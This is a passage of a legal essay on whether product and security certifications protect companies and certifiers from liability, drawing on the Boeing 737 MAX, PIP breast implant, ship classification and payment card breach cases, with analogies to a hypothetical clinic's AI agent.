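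Many of the planes did not match their certified design, which included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software error had disabled the alert on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorized representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. The FAA's acting head later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, every plane had to have a working one. The disabled alert would probably count as a manufacturing defect, so the families could have argued this point without an expert on how MCAS worked. They would still have had to show that a working alert would have saved the plane.

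### The crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. The same plane had malfunctioned the day before, when a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain left this out of the maintenance report. On March 10, 2019, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

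Boeing had other people to blame. A Florida workshop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, a mechanic had installed it, and critics faulted the pilots on both flights. In an ordinary lawsuit, each of these could have led to a long dispute about cause.

### The criminal case for deceiving the regulator

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Because the alleged crime was deceiving the certifier, prosecutors did not need to prove that the plane was defective. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which would end the case if Boeing kept its terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

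Prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting the victims' families, who asked Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas to set it aside. In October 2022 he recognized relatives of the dead as representatives of crime victims. According to the Justice Department, Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, two years after admitting responsibility. The next month O'Connor ruled that prosecutors had violated the families' right to confer, but that he had no authority to change the agreement. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

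The department finally chose not to prosecute. Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). That argument had some support, since in March 2022 a Texas jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot and the only person tried over the MAX, of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal.

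O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. He held that he could not reject the deal, though he thought it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed, and on March 31 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that the law on crime victims' rights does not let victims challenge the merits of a dismissal, and it found that prosecutors had not misled the families in the 2025 talks. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026).

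### The exchange of November 2021 and the verdicts since

The families' claims for compensation went to the federal court in Chicago, where Boeing then had its headquarters. The families had little chance of successfully suing the FAA, because the Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the government is immune from negligence claims over how the agency chooses to check aircraft.

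In November 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines cases. It admitted that it had produced an airplane with an unsafe condition that caused the families' losses. It also agreed not to contest Illinois as the place to decide the damages, which mattered to families from countries where courts award less. In exchange, the families gave up punitive damages, their claims against two suppliers, and a trial about fault, in which a jury would have heard how Boeing designed MCAS and what it told the FAA.

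The punitive damages are hard to value. Washington State, where Boeing designed the plane, generally does not allow them, and in 2021 Illinois did not usually allow them for wrongful deaths. The families may therefore have given up money they would never have won. Losing the public trial probably mattered more, at least to those who wanted executives to answer questions under oath.

Most families have since settled on undisclosed terms, and three have gone to a verdict. In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August a third awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer with the UN World Food Programme (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Before the Ryan trial,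 Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* predicted that it would be the most evidence-packed so far. The trial lasted about ten days (Corry, *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker*, 2026).

Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband was killed in the 2019 crash, refused to settle because she wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable. Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that during the trial she heard the company admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. But because Boeing had conceded liability, the three juries only had to decide how much the families had lost.

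### Whether the certificate protected Boeing

Because Boeing conceded, no jury had to weigh the certificate against the evidence about MCAS. Boeing paid as if it had never had a certificate, and the three verdicts alone come to about $107 million, but that doesn't show the certificate was worthless in court. A case about a much smaller plane is better authority on that question.

In 2005 David Sikkelee died when his Cessna lost power after takeoff and crashed in North Carolina. His widow argued that the carburetor's design let screws work loose, so that too much fuel reached the engine. Lycoming, which made the engine, argued that federal law displaced her claim because the FAA had certified the engine, and the trial judge agreed. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed, holding that federal law does not displace all state law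 on aircraft design. One of its reasons was that Congress passed a law in 1994 barring most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, which would have been unnecessary if certification already blocked such suits.

Lycoming's remaining, narrower defense was that it could not have obeyed both the FAA and a state jury, because a maker needs the agency's approval to make a significant change to a certified design. The same court rejected this 2–1 in 2018, because Lycoming could have asked for approval and nothing indicated that the FAA would have refused. The dissenting judge thought the need for approval was enough to defeat the claim. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case. Another federal appeals court had let a design claim against a certified plane proceed in *Cleveland v. Piper Aircraft* (1993), so the rule does not rest on *Sikkelee* alone.

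In an American aircraft case, a certificate can still help the manufacturer, mainly as evidence that it took care. It can also block a claim if the FAA would clearly have refused to approve the safer design. Boeing was in a poor position to use either argument. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the rules, and Boeing could have told a jury the same. But a jury would probably have discounted this, because in January 2021 Boeing admitted responsibility for a conspiracy to mislead the FAA. The certificate therefore added to Boeing's legal exposure, since the criminal charge concerned what the company told the FAA to get it.

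If aviation had a rule like the SAFETY Act's, the families would have had to prove that Boeing deliberately deceived the FAA. The evidence for that was unusually strong, but a jury acquitted the one man tried for it. A civil jury requires less certainty than a criminal one, but much of the committee's evidence was about information Boeing did not volunteer, and a company can plausibly say that the FAA never asked for it.

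### Where the families' evidence came from

The MAX case also gives little support to the idea that certification helps victims by creating a file they can later use. The most damaging documents, including the simulator result, the 2013 minutes and the 2016 emails about faulty readings, were in Boeing's own records rather than the FAA's file. A claimant who had obtained only the FAA's file would have seen a description of a modest addition to speed trim.

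Certification helped the families indirectly. Boeing's employees wrote down how they planned to describe MCAS because they had to persuade a regulator. The FAA's file was thin, but it showed what Boeing had told the agency, and investigators could compare that with what Boeing knew. Congress and the Justice Department also had a reason to investigate because a federal agency had approved the plane. Families can demand internal records in discovery whether or not a product is certified, but here Congress had published many of them before Boeing conceded liability. Those records probably contributed to the concession, although Boeing's main aim may have been to avoid a trial about fault.

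All this followed two crashes that killed 346 people. Sikkelee's widow had no congressional investigation to draw on, and her claim was in the courts for more than a decade, with much of that time spent on whether she could sue.

If the clinic's vendor held a certificate with the same legal effect as an aircraft's, the patient could still sue over the agent's design. In discovery, she should ask for both the vendor's internal test results and what it sent the certifier, because a congressional investigation is unlikely to obtain them.

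## PIP breast implants: suing the body that issued the certificate

The families of the 737 MAX victims had little chance of winning against the FAA, but Boeing had the money to compensate them. By contrast, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone, went into liquidation two weeks after French inspectors found the gel in March 2010. TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that had certified PIP, was solvent, and European law required it to carry liability insurance. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), and thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

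### What the certifier was paid to check

A maker puts the CE mark on a medical device to declare that the device meets European requirements. For all but the least risky devices, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government has designated for this work. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

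TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, worked mostly with documents. It reviewed PIP's quality system, the written procedures for buying materials, making the implants and inspecting them. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, it also reviewed a design dossier, which named a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil as the filling. It visited the factory periodically to check whether PIP followed its procedures. The law allowed it to arrive unannounced and to test products, but it did neither. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), a statement on the litigation, TÜV Rheinland said that it had never tested the implants and had certified only the quality system, as the rules for such devices required.

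The CE mark meant that PIP's procedures had satisfied the auditors and that its design was acceptable on paper. A patient could easily have taken it to mean that an independent laboratory had examined her implant.

### How the gel got past the auditors

PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002. Industrial silicone cost a seventh as much as the medical grade, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the criminal investigation found that employees deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's purchasing database. They also hid the gel itself before audits, which they could always do because TÜV Rheinland announced every visit.

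But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Auditors visited that November and recorded other problems but did not notice the lack of gel purchases.

TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the mismatch was hard to see. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made other kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for old stock and canceled orders. TÜV Rheinland said nobody does this without a reason for suspicion, and that there seemed to be none because PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until the end of 2009. This argument is reasonable for a small shortfall but much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the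 gel, after a steep fall in purchases, which could only be innocent if PIP had an enormous stockpile.

### Schmitt: no duty to search, but a duty to react

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that the certifier had a contract only with PIP and that its work was not meant to protect patients, so holding it liable to them would extend its liability indefinitely. The court also found that the certifier was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

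Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what European law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, the Court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the maker's business records. The medical devices directive provided only that a notified body "may" make unannounced visits.

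That discretion is limited, however, by the certifier's duty to withdraw or suspend a certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. The certifier could not fulfil this duty if it were free to ignore warning signs, so when there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to find out and act on what it finds.

The Court disagreed with the German appeal court and held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who receive the device. This did not in itself entitle patients to sue, because the directive did not mention compensation from certifiers, and the Court did not think the compulsory insurance was enough to imply it. The Court left the conditions of liability to national law, but a country may not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

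A certifier clearly must act on a warning sign it has noticed, but the ruling left open whether it must also act on one that its auditors had in front of them and missed. The outcome of the later cases depended on that question.

Before the question was settled, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* advised notified bodies to make unannounced visits and to compare a maker's purchases of crucial materials with its output. That comparison would have caught PIP. A 2017 EU regulation made surprise audits compulsory, so a certifier in a new case could no longer argue that the law required only announced visits.

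### Why the claims failed in Germany

In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any sign of a problem it should have acted on. The company counts more than 240 decisions against claimants in Germany, by 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and says the last case ended in 2023. It also reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected claims.

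TÜV Rheinland presents these results as proof that it did nothing wrong, but the law was less favorable to it than they suggest. In February 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that the rules on notified bodies protect patients, so a certifier that breaks them can be liable to injured patients. The court sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. After that ruling, the main obstacle for a German claimant was proving a breach.

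### What the French claimants proved

In France, a claimant must prove fault, harm and a causal link between them, and the courts took ten years to agree on whether TÜV Rheinland had been at fault. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable and ordered advance payments of about €3,400 each to some 1,700 women, pending medical assessments. *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2015) reported that the company had paid €5.8 million by the time the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found in 2015 that it was not at fault. According to AP, the women then had to pay the money back, until the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in October 2018. It did so, according to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale, because the appeal judges had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought far too little gel for the implants it sold.

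In February 2021, the Aix-en-Provence appeal court ruled in a second group of cases that TÜV Rheinland was liable. It was the first appeal court to do so, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021). The ruling covered more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland liable that May. On May 25, 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in both cases.

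The claimants first had to show that there was a warning sign. In Schmitt's case, the German courts had proceeded on the basis that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records. In France, the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The French courts also found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at the audits between November 2004 and February 2009. On this evidence, the auditors had access to the figures, and the judges treated the missing gel as an obvious anomaly. The different outcomes in the two countries probably result as much from this evidence as from any difference in law.

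In the Paris case reviewed in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the auditors had repeatedly recorded serious problems with sterilization and complaint handling, and at one point they could not check PIP's complaints database. They played these problems down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

The Paris judges also found that the French subsidiary whose staff did most of the auditing had grown steadily closer to PIP. It managed the commercial relationship between PIP and the German certifier and set the certifier's fee. The courts held the subsidiary liable as well.

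The claimants then had to show that a proper response would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland objected that a surprise visit is not a police search, and that auditors visiting about sterilization would have had no reason to look for gel. The courts answered that employees hid the drums only when they expected auditors, so auditors would have found them on an unannounced visit. The Aix judges added that asking NuSil about its deliveries would have been enough.

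TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) also points out that the criminal courts named the company as a victim of the fraud. This is true, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence partly for deceiving it. But that does not show the company was careful, because a certifier can be deceived through its own carelessness, and checking what the maker tells it is a large part of its job.

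### Which women can recover, and how much

The date on which the certifier should have acted determines who can be compensated, and the Cour de cassation found fault with the dates chosen by both appeal courts. The Aix judges held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001. The Cour de cassation quashed this part of the ruling as self-contradictory, since PIP did not switch gels until late 2002 and the Aix court itself had faulted the auditors for an audit in November 2004. The Paris judges chose September 2006, which the Cour de cassation found too late in the case of one distributor, because the lack of NuSil purchases in 2004 would already have justified a surprise visit. A woman who received her implants before the 2004 audit will probably struggle to win compensation, because even an alert auditor would have acted too late to help her.

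The Paris ruling was generous to the claimants on other points. Because health authorities had advised regular checks or removal, women whose implants had not ruptured could recover for anxiety, and they did not each have to produce medical evidence of distress. They could also recover for the violation of their right to health. The court awarded provisional sums of €3,000 under each heading.

Women outside Europe could claim too. TÜV Rheinland argued that the CE mark has no legal force in Colombia or Brazil, but the judges found that buyers there relied on it and that several governments stopped sales once the French authorities warned about the implants. Suspending the certificate in time would therefore have protected those women as well. Distributors and a clinic that had used the implants also joined the litigation.

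Almost nobody else could pay. PIP had no money, and its convicted managers had little. PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to have the policies annulled. In 2015 a French court made Allianz set up a compensation scheme, but the cover was limited to harm in France. The EU's highest court held in 2020 that European law did not forbid that limit.

The sums awarded are modest. In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). The lawyers expected these awards to set a benchmark for other victims. Three months later, the Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments can also be appealed. The Cour de cassation was still ruling on the certifier's liability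 in January and June 2024 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). French courts have settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, but a claimant must still show that her own implant was sold after the certifier should have acted.

### The older answer from shipping

English courts faced a similar question decades earlier over classification societies, private bodies that survey ships and certify them as sound. A ship without such a certificate has trouble getting insurance or cargo.

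The bulk carrier *Nicholas H* developed a crack in its hull in 1986 while carrying lead and zinc. A surveyor for its classification society first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail with temporary welds, and it sank about a week later. International rules capped what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo owners recovered only $500,000 of their loss of about $6 million. They sued the society for the rest. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four votes to one that the society owed them no duty of care, even if the surveyor had been careless.

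Lord Steyn's main reason was that international rules already divided the risk between ship and cargo owners, who had bought insurance on that basis. He also feared that societies open to such claims would become defensive and might refuse to survey the riskiest ships, which most need surveying. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, saw an ordinary case of carelessness that had caused physical damage.

However, the owner cannot avoid liability by showing that it hired experts. In *Riverstone Meat v Lancashire Shipping* (1961), seawater damaged canned tongue on the *Muncaster Castle* because a fitter had not tightened the nuts on some inspection covers. The fitter worked for reputable repairers, whom the owner had hired to prepare the ship for a survey. Under the rules for carriage by sea, the owner had to prove that it had exercised due diligence to make the ship seaworthy. The House of Lords held that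 choosing a competent contractor did not prove this, because the contractor's carelessness counted as the owner's. The same reasoning applies to a surveyor.

Together, the two cases place the whole burden on the certificate's holder. This is tolerable for cargo, because the holder and the cargo owner usually both have insurance, but it works badly for a patient whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt.

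### Should certifiers be liable?

One argument against liability is that a notified body earns only a modest fee for each audit but could owe enormous damages. If all 300,000 women recovered the €6,000 that the Paris court awarded provisionally, the total would be €1.8 billion. A certifier facing that risk might leave the market, refuse risky products or raise its prices until small makers could not afford a certificate. It would also be paying for a fraud that the maker committed and worked to hide. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, reflects some of this reasoning and would give immunity to bodies that verify AI.

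One reply is that the duty in *Schmitt* is narrow, because a certifier does not guarantee the product and is liable only if it fails to act on evidence of a problem. The other is that a patient's right to sue is one of the few incentives for a certifier to be strict. The client chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier may lose its client to a competitor. The conduct of PIP's auditors shows what can happen without that right. American courts have weighed similar arguments about insurers that inspect carelessly.

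Lord Steyn's reasoning in *The Nicholas H* is hard to apply to patients. The cargo owners in that case were insured merchants, trading under rules that fixed in advance who bore which loss. A woman choosing implants had not agreed to any such division of risk, and she had no practical way to check the gel.

There is little evidence on whether certifiers would withdraw if they faced liability. TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices in Europe after more than a decade of litigation. The number of notified bodies for devices fell during those years, but the EU was also tightening its requirements for them, which is the more likely cause. The fear of withdrawal is a good argument against unlimited liability, but not against any liability at all. Legislators worried about withdrawal could cap damages at the amount of insurance a certifier must carry, as the SAFETY Act does for sellers of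 anti-terrorism technology.

If the clinic and the vendor could both pay, the patient who got the wrong dose would have little reason to sue the agent's certifier. If they could not, she would have to prove that the certifier had seen or overlooked a sign of wrong doses, such as earlier complaints in records it reviewed, and that acting on it would have stopped the message that injured her.

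## Payment card security: certificates withdrawn after a breach

French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable because it left PIP's certificate in place too long. In the payment card industry, companies tend to lose their certificates quickly after a breach. Typically, an outside assessor finds a company compliant with the industry's security standard, thieves break in, and the card networks then conclude that the company was out of compliance at the time and charge it for the losses.

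### The standard and the contracts behind it

Visa, MasterCard, American Express and Discover created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in 2004. Its twelve broad requirements break down into more than 200 detailed ones. For example, a company must remove the default accounts that come with its software and monitor critical files for tampering. Under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2024), everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data must meet all of the requirements and keep meeting them.

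How a company proves that it meets the security requirements depends on its size. The card networks set stricter rules for merchants with more than six million card transactions a year, according to Vijayan (2015), writing for IBM. Such a merchant normally hires an outside assessor, who inspects a sample of its systems once a year and reports whether the merchant meets each requirement. Small shops mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

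No regulator enforces any of this. According to the Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* (2014), banks and card companies decide under private contracts who was at fault and keep the fines secret.

If thieves copy a card, the bank that issued it refunds the customer and sends a new one. Visa and MasterCard have programs that recover some of that money by billing the bank that handles the merchant's card payments, which passes the bill on to the merchant. To recover the money in court, the issuing bank would have to prove that the merchant was negligent. Under the network's rules, the issuing bank receives its share without going to court, and the merchant has to contest the bill if it disagrees.

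### Hannaford: certified while the thieves were inside

Thieves began copying card numbers from Hannaford Bros., a New England supermarket chain, on December 7, 2007. Hannaford received a certificate of full compliance 82 days later, on February 27, 2008. The same day, the company that processed its card payments warned it of a problem with customers' accounts, according to Pereira (2008), in *Industry Standard Hasn't Prevented Recent Breaches*. Hannaford did not shut the thieves out until March 10.

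Hackers took 4.2 million card numbers from Hannaford, which knew of about 1,800 cases of fraud a week later, according to 6abc's *Breach exposes millions of credit cards* (2008). Digital Transactions' *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked* suggested that this might be the first publicly known breach of a PCI-compliant merchant. Hannaford lost its certification immediately after the breach, according to Supermarket News.

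The assessor may have done its job properly, since this kind of assessment checks whether a company has the required controls and does not include a search for intruders. But a reader of the certificate would probably not have realized that a company could receive one while a theft was in progress.

Customers sued Hannaford, and their case depended on whether they had lost anything. The trial judge dismissed the claims of 20 of the 21 named plaintiffs, most of whom had got their money back from their banks. In October 2011 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit revived the negligence and implied contract claims of customers who had paid for replacement cards or theft protection. The law firm Perkins Coie reported that in March 2013 the trial judge refused to let them sue as a group, because they had no expert who could prove the group's total losses. Few people will sue alone over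 the price of a replacement card, so no jury considered whether Hannaford had been careful or what its certificate was worth.

### Heartland: a processor that fell off the list

Heartland Payment Systems, which carried card transactions between banks and about 170,000 merchants, obtained its payment card security certificate in April 2008. According to a Department of Justice indictment, hackers had attacked its corporate network around December 26, 2007, and the attack led to malware on its payment system and the theft of more than 130 million card numbers. Heartland announced the breach on January 20, 2009.

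In March, Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant processors and said it would put the company on probation for two years after recertification, as Electronic Payments International reported. According to Heartland's own account in *Heartland’s annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (2009), Visa had told the company that it believed Heartland had broken its rules and intended to fine the banks that sponsored Heartland in the Visa system. Those banks could then recover the fines from Heartland, along with other banks' fraud losses and the cost of new cards.

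Visa returned Heartland to its list on May 4 after a new assessment, according to the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2009) in *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List*. Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that issued Visa cards. It also settled with MasterCard for $41.4 million and with American Express for $3.54 million, according to Digital Transactions' *Heartland, MasterCard Forge a $41 Million Data-Breach Settlement*. Heartland Payment Systems' *2009 Annual Report* puts the cost of the breach that year at $128.9 million before tax, which turned a profit into a loss.

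Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, seemed to blame the assessors who had told the company it was compliant. *An open letter to Heartland CEO Robert Carr* (Dissent, 2009) quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull's reply that compliance holds at a point in time. Someone can leave a bank's vault unlocked the day after an auditor inspects it.

Mogull is right about what an assessment proves, but the analogy makes Heartland's assessors look a little better than they should, since by April the hackers had been attacking the company for almost four months. The attack started on the corporate network, though, so the assessors may have been right about the payment system at the time. Either way, the certificate gave Heartland no protection against the card networks, because the contracts let them decide whether it had complied.

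### Target, and the banks that sued its assessor

The security company Trustwave certified the retailer Target as compliant on September 20, 2013. Target's chief financial officer gives this date in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* (Mulligan, 2014). At about the same time, attackers stole the login of a refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network. They used it to get in on November 12, 53 days after the certification. Between November 27 and December 18, they captured the details of some 40 million cards at the registers. They also took personal information on up to 70 million people.

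*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, says that Target's security software raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the program for sending out the stolen data, but Target's staff did not act on them. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12.

The committee's staff also listed PCI DSS requirements that Target might not have met, including a second login step for remote access and the removal of default accounts. The list was tentative and drew on press reports and outside analyses. For instance, the contractor probably logged in to a billing system that was technically separate from the registers, so the second login step may not have been required there.

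In its March 2014 annual filing, Target said an independent assessor had found its payment network compliant the previous fall. It predicted that the investigator working for the card networks would claim the opposite, the Star Tribune reported.

On March 24, 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave in Chicago. They alleged that Trustwave had "failed to live up to its promises, or to meet industry standards", according to JD Supra. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had never outsourced its data security to Trustwave and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out* reported that Trustmark had withdrawn the day before he published his reply. Green Bank withdrew on March 31. Larose's *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (2014) attributed both withdrawals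 to a mistaken allegation about Trustwave.

So the banks' case collapsed within about a week, and no court considered the harder question of whether an assessor owes anything to the banks that bear the losses when its client's security fails. The banks would have faced the same difficulty as the PIP claimants, because they would have had to show that Trustwave overlooked something in September that later let the attackers in, and the certificate was issued seven weeks before the break-in.

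The claims against Target itself went much further. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed a group of banks to sue for negligence. The banks' lawyers questioned 36 witnesses and reviewed more than 400,000 of Target's documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2015). Target settled in December 2015 for about $39.4 million without admitting liability. Almost half of this was the $19.1 million that MasterCard had already charged Target under the network's rules. Visa card issuers received about $63.5 million in a separate deal, and customers received $10 million.

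Those two bank settlements total roughly $103 million, about half of an early estimate of $200 million for replacing the cards. By January 2016 the breach had cost Target $291 million, of which it expected its insurers to cover $90 million. Because everyone settled, nobody ruled on whether Target had complied with PCI DSS on the day the attackers got in.

### Why investigators find a failed control

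In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, defended the standard at a conference in Washington, saying that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach (CU Times, 2009). Computerworld reported her view that the Heartland breach would not have happened if the company had stayed compliant. Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called this a clever get-out, because Heartland had held a certificate that Visa could disown as soon as the company was breached.

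Richey's statement may well have been true, but it is much weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds because of how the card networks arrive at such findings.

An investigator after a theft knows the thieves' route and can examine every control along it, whereas the assessor had to sample hundreds of controls without knowing where an attack would come. Some requirements are also nearly defined by results. If a company has to detect tampering with critical files and nobody noticed the malware for two weeks, the investigator can record a failure with little further inquiry. According to Target, the investigator in its case also worked on behalf of the card networks, whose member banks stood to gain from a finding of non-compliance.

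Even without any of this, the size of the standard makes a failure likely. If a company keeps each of 200 controls working 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all 200 are working on a given day is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. An investigator with enough time would find a failed control at about seven in eight such companies, breached or not. To know whether compliance prevents breaches, Visa would have had to investigate unbreached companies just as thoroughly.

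Some of the failures were real and serious, however. Target's staff apparently ignored alarms from software the company had bought to detect intrusions. Visa's *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (2015) listed the usual causes of large American merchant breaches, such as poor separation between the card systems and the rest of the network. Most of these merchants had passed their assessment before the breach, but their systems no longer matched what the assessor had seen. Vijayan explains that a certified company can fall out of compliance just by adding a server or new software.

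A certificate's value as evidence after a breach depends on the type of claim. Under the card contracts, the company must have met every requirement on the day of the breach, and an earlier certificate has almost no bearing on that. Negligence depends only on whether the company took reasonable care, so a recent certificate is useful evidence. A company that hired a competent assessor and fixed the problems the assessor found may have been careful and still had a control fail. Hannaford, Heartland and Target could all have argued this to a jury, but the claims that cost them most came through the card networks.

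### Ohio's defense and its copies

Ohio tried to give careful companies firmer protection with its Data Protection Act, which Governor John Kasich signed on August 3, 2018. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* explains that the law gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, after a data breach.

To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) lists the frameworks, which include several federal standards and, for businesses that handle cards, PCI DSS. The statute also requires those businesses to follow a second listed framework.

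The company has the burden of proof, and because it must "maintain" and "comply with" its program, an old certificate is not enough. It must show that people were following the program at the time of the breach. Placing the burden on the company is sensible, since it holds the logs and the change records. The law is more lenient than the card networks in one respect, because a program that "reasonably" conforms can presumably still qualify despite a single failed control.

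The defense does not apply to claims based on a contract or a statute, according to Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure*. It would therefore not have protected Heartland or Target from the networks' bills, or Target from the banks' claims under Minnesota's card security statute.

Utah passed a similar affirmative defense, according to the law firm Connell Foley, and Iowa passed one in 2023. Connecticut in 2021 and Texas in 2025 adopted a weaker version, in which a conforming program protects a company only from punitive damages. Texas limited it to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

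No published ruling appears to have cleared a company under Ohio's law or any of its copies. The laws may still be useful, because trial courts issue many rulings without publishing them and a defense can lower a settlement without reaching a judge. But most data breach suits settle or, like the Hannaford customers' case, fail over damages, so companies that spent money on a program to qualify for the defense still don't know how much proof a court will require.

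### The date on the certificate and the date of the harm

A certificate is evidence of a system's state on the day of the assessment, but a claim concerns its state on the day of the harm. A supermarket's registers change slowly, so a yearly assessment might still describe them fairly well some months later. Vendors of AI agents may swap models or rewrite instructions every week, which would produce about fifty versions between yearly assessments.

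More frequent assessments would narrow the gap, but the company's own records are likely to matter more. If it saves each version with the date and test results, it can show what was running on the day of the harm and how that differed from what the assessor saw. These records can also hurt the company, since they would show any tests it skipped. A company that relies on its certificate should expect the other side to ask for them.

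If the clinic's vendor produces a certificate from March and the agent sent the wrong dose in June, the patient's lawyer should ask about everything the vendor changed between those dates. Under a law like Ohio's for AI agents, the vendor would have to prove that its safeguards were still working in June, while in an ordinary negligence case the patient would have to prove that they were not.

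## Automated driving: Tesla's Autopilot verdict and Britain's authorization law

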